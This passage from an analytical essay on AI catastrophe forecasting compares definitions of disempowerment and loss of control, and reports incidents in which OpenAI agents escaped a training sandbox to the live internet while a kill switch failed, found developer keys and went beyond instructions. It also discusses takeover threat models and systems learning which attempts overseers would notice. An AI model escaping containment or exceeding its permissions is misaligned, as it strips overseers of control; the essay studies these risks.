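The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, objected to framing the question as whether a catastrophe will happen by a certain date. He would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In strategy board games, players often think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning even though the game isn't over. A player who only asks whether they will lose in the next few turns may feel much safer than they are.

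Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to imagine one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would succeed. Safety requires that nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 97 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoided it would be only 54 percent.

Lifland's probabilities for the argument's six premises are 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 30 percent. He would raise this to 35 or 40 percent to include existential catastrophes caused by AI in any way. On his numbers, the chance of harm that stops short of permanent disempowerment is 7.9 percent, almost the same as Carlsmith's 8.1, although Lifland thinks catastrophe is about six times as likely as Carlsmith does.

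His objection bears on that 8 percent. The calculation counts those worlds as ones where the fifth premise is false, but many of them would be dangerous in 2070. APS systems would exist, people would still want to build them, and safe ones would still be much harder to make. If the chance of crossing the threshold after 2070 were 2 percent a year, it would come to 64 percent over the next 50 years, and 64 percent of 8.1 percent is 5.2 percent. Adding that would roughly double Carlsmith's probability of permanent disempowerment.

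Carlsmith accepted that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower it, and said the report could have stressed this more. But he thought a forecast of whether the future goes well would be too broad, because it would have to include nuclear war, misuse of obedient AI and everything else that could go wrong. Lifland replied that a stable state needn't be an ideal one. Lifland seems right, and asking whether the future is stable would fit the argument better than asking whether it is good. It wouldn't replace the fifth premise, though, because a world can be unstable for a century without anyone losing power.

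### Questions that draw the line elsewhere

Many published probabilities of AI catastrophe are for a different event than the one in this argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey, in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some of them estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median estimate was 5 percent.

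This wording still requires permanence, but "similarly" also requires the disempowerment to be about as severe as extinction. If AI systems ran the world and kept everyone healthy and rich, the fifth premise would be true, but a researcher could reasonably deny that this was as severe as extinction. The survey question is broader in other ways. It includes extinction caused by terrorists using an obedient AI system, and a gradual loss of influence that no AI system sought.

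Other researchers in the same survey answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent. Every event that fits the narrow question also fits the broad one, so a consistent person couldn't give the narrow one a higher probability. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that mentioning a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. A difference of 5 percentage points between two surveys may therefore not reflect any difference in what people believe about AI.

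Christiano avoided some of this confusion by giving separate figures in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. The 46 percent includes the 22 points for takeover, 9 for extinction without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war, and 15 for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Only the takeover portion, less than half of the total, could satisfy the fifth premise. He also gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 of those 20 points involving a takeover. People sometimes quote the 20 percent as his takeover figure because the two numbers are so close.

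Risk estimates also depend on the death toll used as the threshold. In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before its adversarial collaboration, the median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period this century, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were about 2 percent and 0.4 percent. Both groups' estimates were four or five times higher for the loss of a tenth of humanity than for extinction.

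| Question | Does it count a comfortable but permanent loss of power? | Does it count disasters without misaligned power-seeking? | Does it count temporary losses of power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's fifth premise | yes | no | no |
| AI Impacts, broad version | doubtful | yes | no |
| Christiano, takeover | yes | no | not specified |
| Christiano, irreversibly damaged future | if it ruins the future | yes | only if the damage lasts |
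| Tournament, a tenth of humanity dies | no | yes | only if enough people die |

The largest effect appeared in the adversarial collaboration. Under its million-year definition of existential catastrophe, the median probability by 2100 was 20 percent among the 11 participants who were worried about AI and 0.12 percent among the 11 sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent, so the ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell from more than 150 to about 1.3. The deadline and the definition changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, but much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon and how completely things would go wrong rather than whether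 AI is dangerous.

### Scales for smaller losses

Regulators and safety researchers usually need to act long before anyone could lose power permanently, so they use definitions that smaller events can meet. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, proposed a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) that grades events by severity and persistence. The mildest grade is *deviation*, followed by *bounded* loss of control, which people can still contain, and *strict* loss of control, which they can't.

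The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a single threshold for "loss of control", which is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Carlsmith's example of an AI system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would qualify, even if the system never did anything with them.

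The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI law, sets the lowest threshold of the three. It calls for developers to assess the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Losing control of a single model counts, even if the loss is temporary. The code also grades actual incidents by how soon a company must report them: within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

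None of these scales measures degrees of disempowerment, which is the subject of the fifth premise. An AI accident that poisoned a continent's farmland for a thousand years would rate high on both severity and persistence, even if humans still governed themselves. If severity means deaths and economic damage, it might be low for a rich population that has lost all influence over civilisation. A scale for the premise would need to measure how much humans can still decide, and nobody has found a good way to do that.

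Grades let people give weight to the 8.1 percent chance of failures short of the threshold. The expected loss is the sum, over all grades, of each grade's probability multiplied by the loss it involves. Suppose that people alive today would lose, on average, 10 percent of the value of their remaining lives in failures short of the threshold and 80 percent in permanent disempowerment. The failures short of the threshold would then contribute 8.11% × 10%, or 0.8 percent, to the expected loss, and permanent disempowerment would contribute 5.41% × 80%, or 4.3 percent. Counting only permanent disempowerment would therefore leave out about a sixth of the expected loss.

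The same omission could be trivial to someone who cares mainly about the next million years. If a failure short of permanent disempowerment reduced the future's value by only 0.02 percent, the whole 8.1 percent would add less than 0.002 percentage points to the expected loss. It would add much more if temporary AI rule did lasting damage.

### The OpenAI pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI reached the live internet. The company had given it a search task and a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the restrictions and got through to a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system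 further. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. The pause ended on 1 October.

It came amid reports of other misbehaviour. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes OpenAI agents that found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others that went beyond their instructions by taking public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere on the internet. Neither incident appeared to expose non-public information. Condon counts the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in some training while the company strengthened its research environments. Its largest planned run was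 still on hold.

The escape doesn't come close to meeting any of the four conditions. The agent gained a connection to a website, and no human lost any say over anything important. The loss of control lasted days at most. The incidents also add little to the combined total, because only power that AI systems keep counts toward it, and there is no sign that these agents kept any.

It also falls short of the fourth premise, which requires a trillion dollars of damage from systems in use. This agent was still in training, and it isn't clear that it was seeking power. It may have treated the live internet as a better way to finish its search, which would be unintended behaviour but only a very small attempt to gain resources.

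On Apollo's scale, the escape looks like a deviation. It doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s threshold, because OpenAI regained control, though some research was delayed. The EU code's definition fits best. It covers humans being unable to reliably direct or shut down a model, which is fairly exactly what happened when the model got round its restrictions while a kill switch failed.

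The incident offers some evidence about the earlier premises. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for misaligned power-seeking in systems weak enough for people to correct, and his examples include attempts to break out of contained environments and gain unauthorised access to resources. He writes that such attempts "should get us very worried" because they show how well the techniques behind a system work. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the company discovered the error through an agent doing a routine task.

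The escape should barely change anyone's estimate of the fifth premise, which is about what happens after failures millions of times as costly. Small escapes are likely whether or not large failures would grow to the threshold. Suppose an incident like this had a 95 percent chance of happening if large failures would grow that far, and an 85 percent chance if they wouldn't. Someone who started at Carlsmith's 40 percent should then move to about 43 percent.

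OpenAI's response is mildly encouraging. Despite fierce competition, it stopped some of its most valuable work for several days and then changed its methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But OpenAI made this correction under the easiest conditions, because it controlled all the hardware and the agent had nowhere to hide. A halt order would not stop copies running on other people's computers.

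A long period without further escapes would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not those systems are safer, because they can better predict which attempts people would notice and stop.
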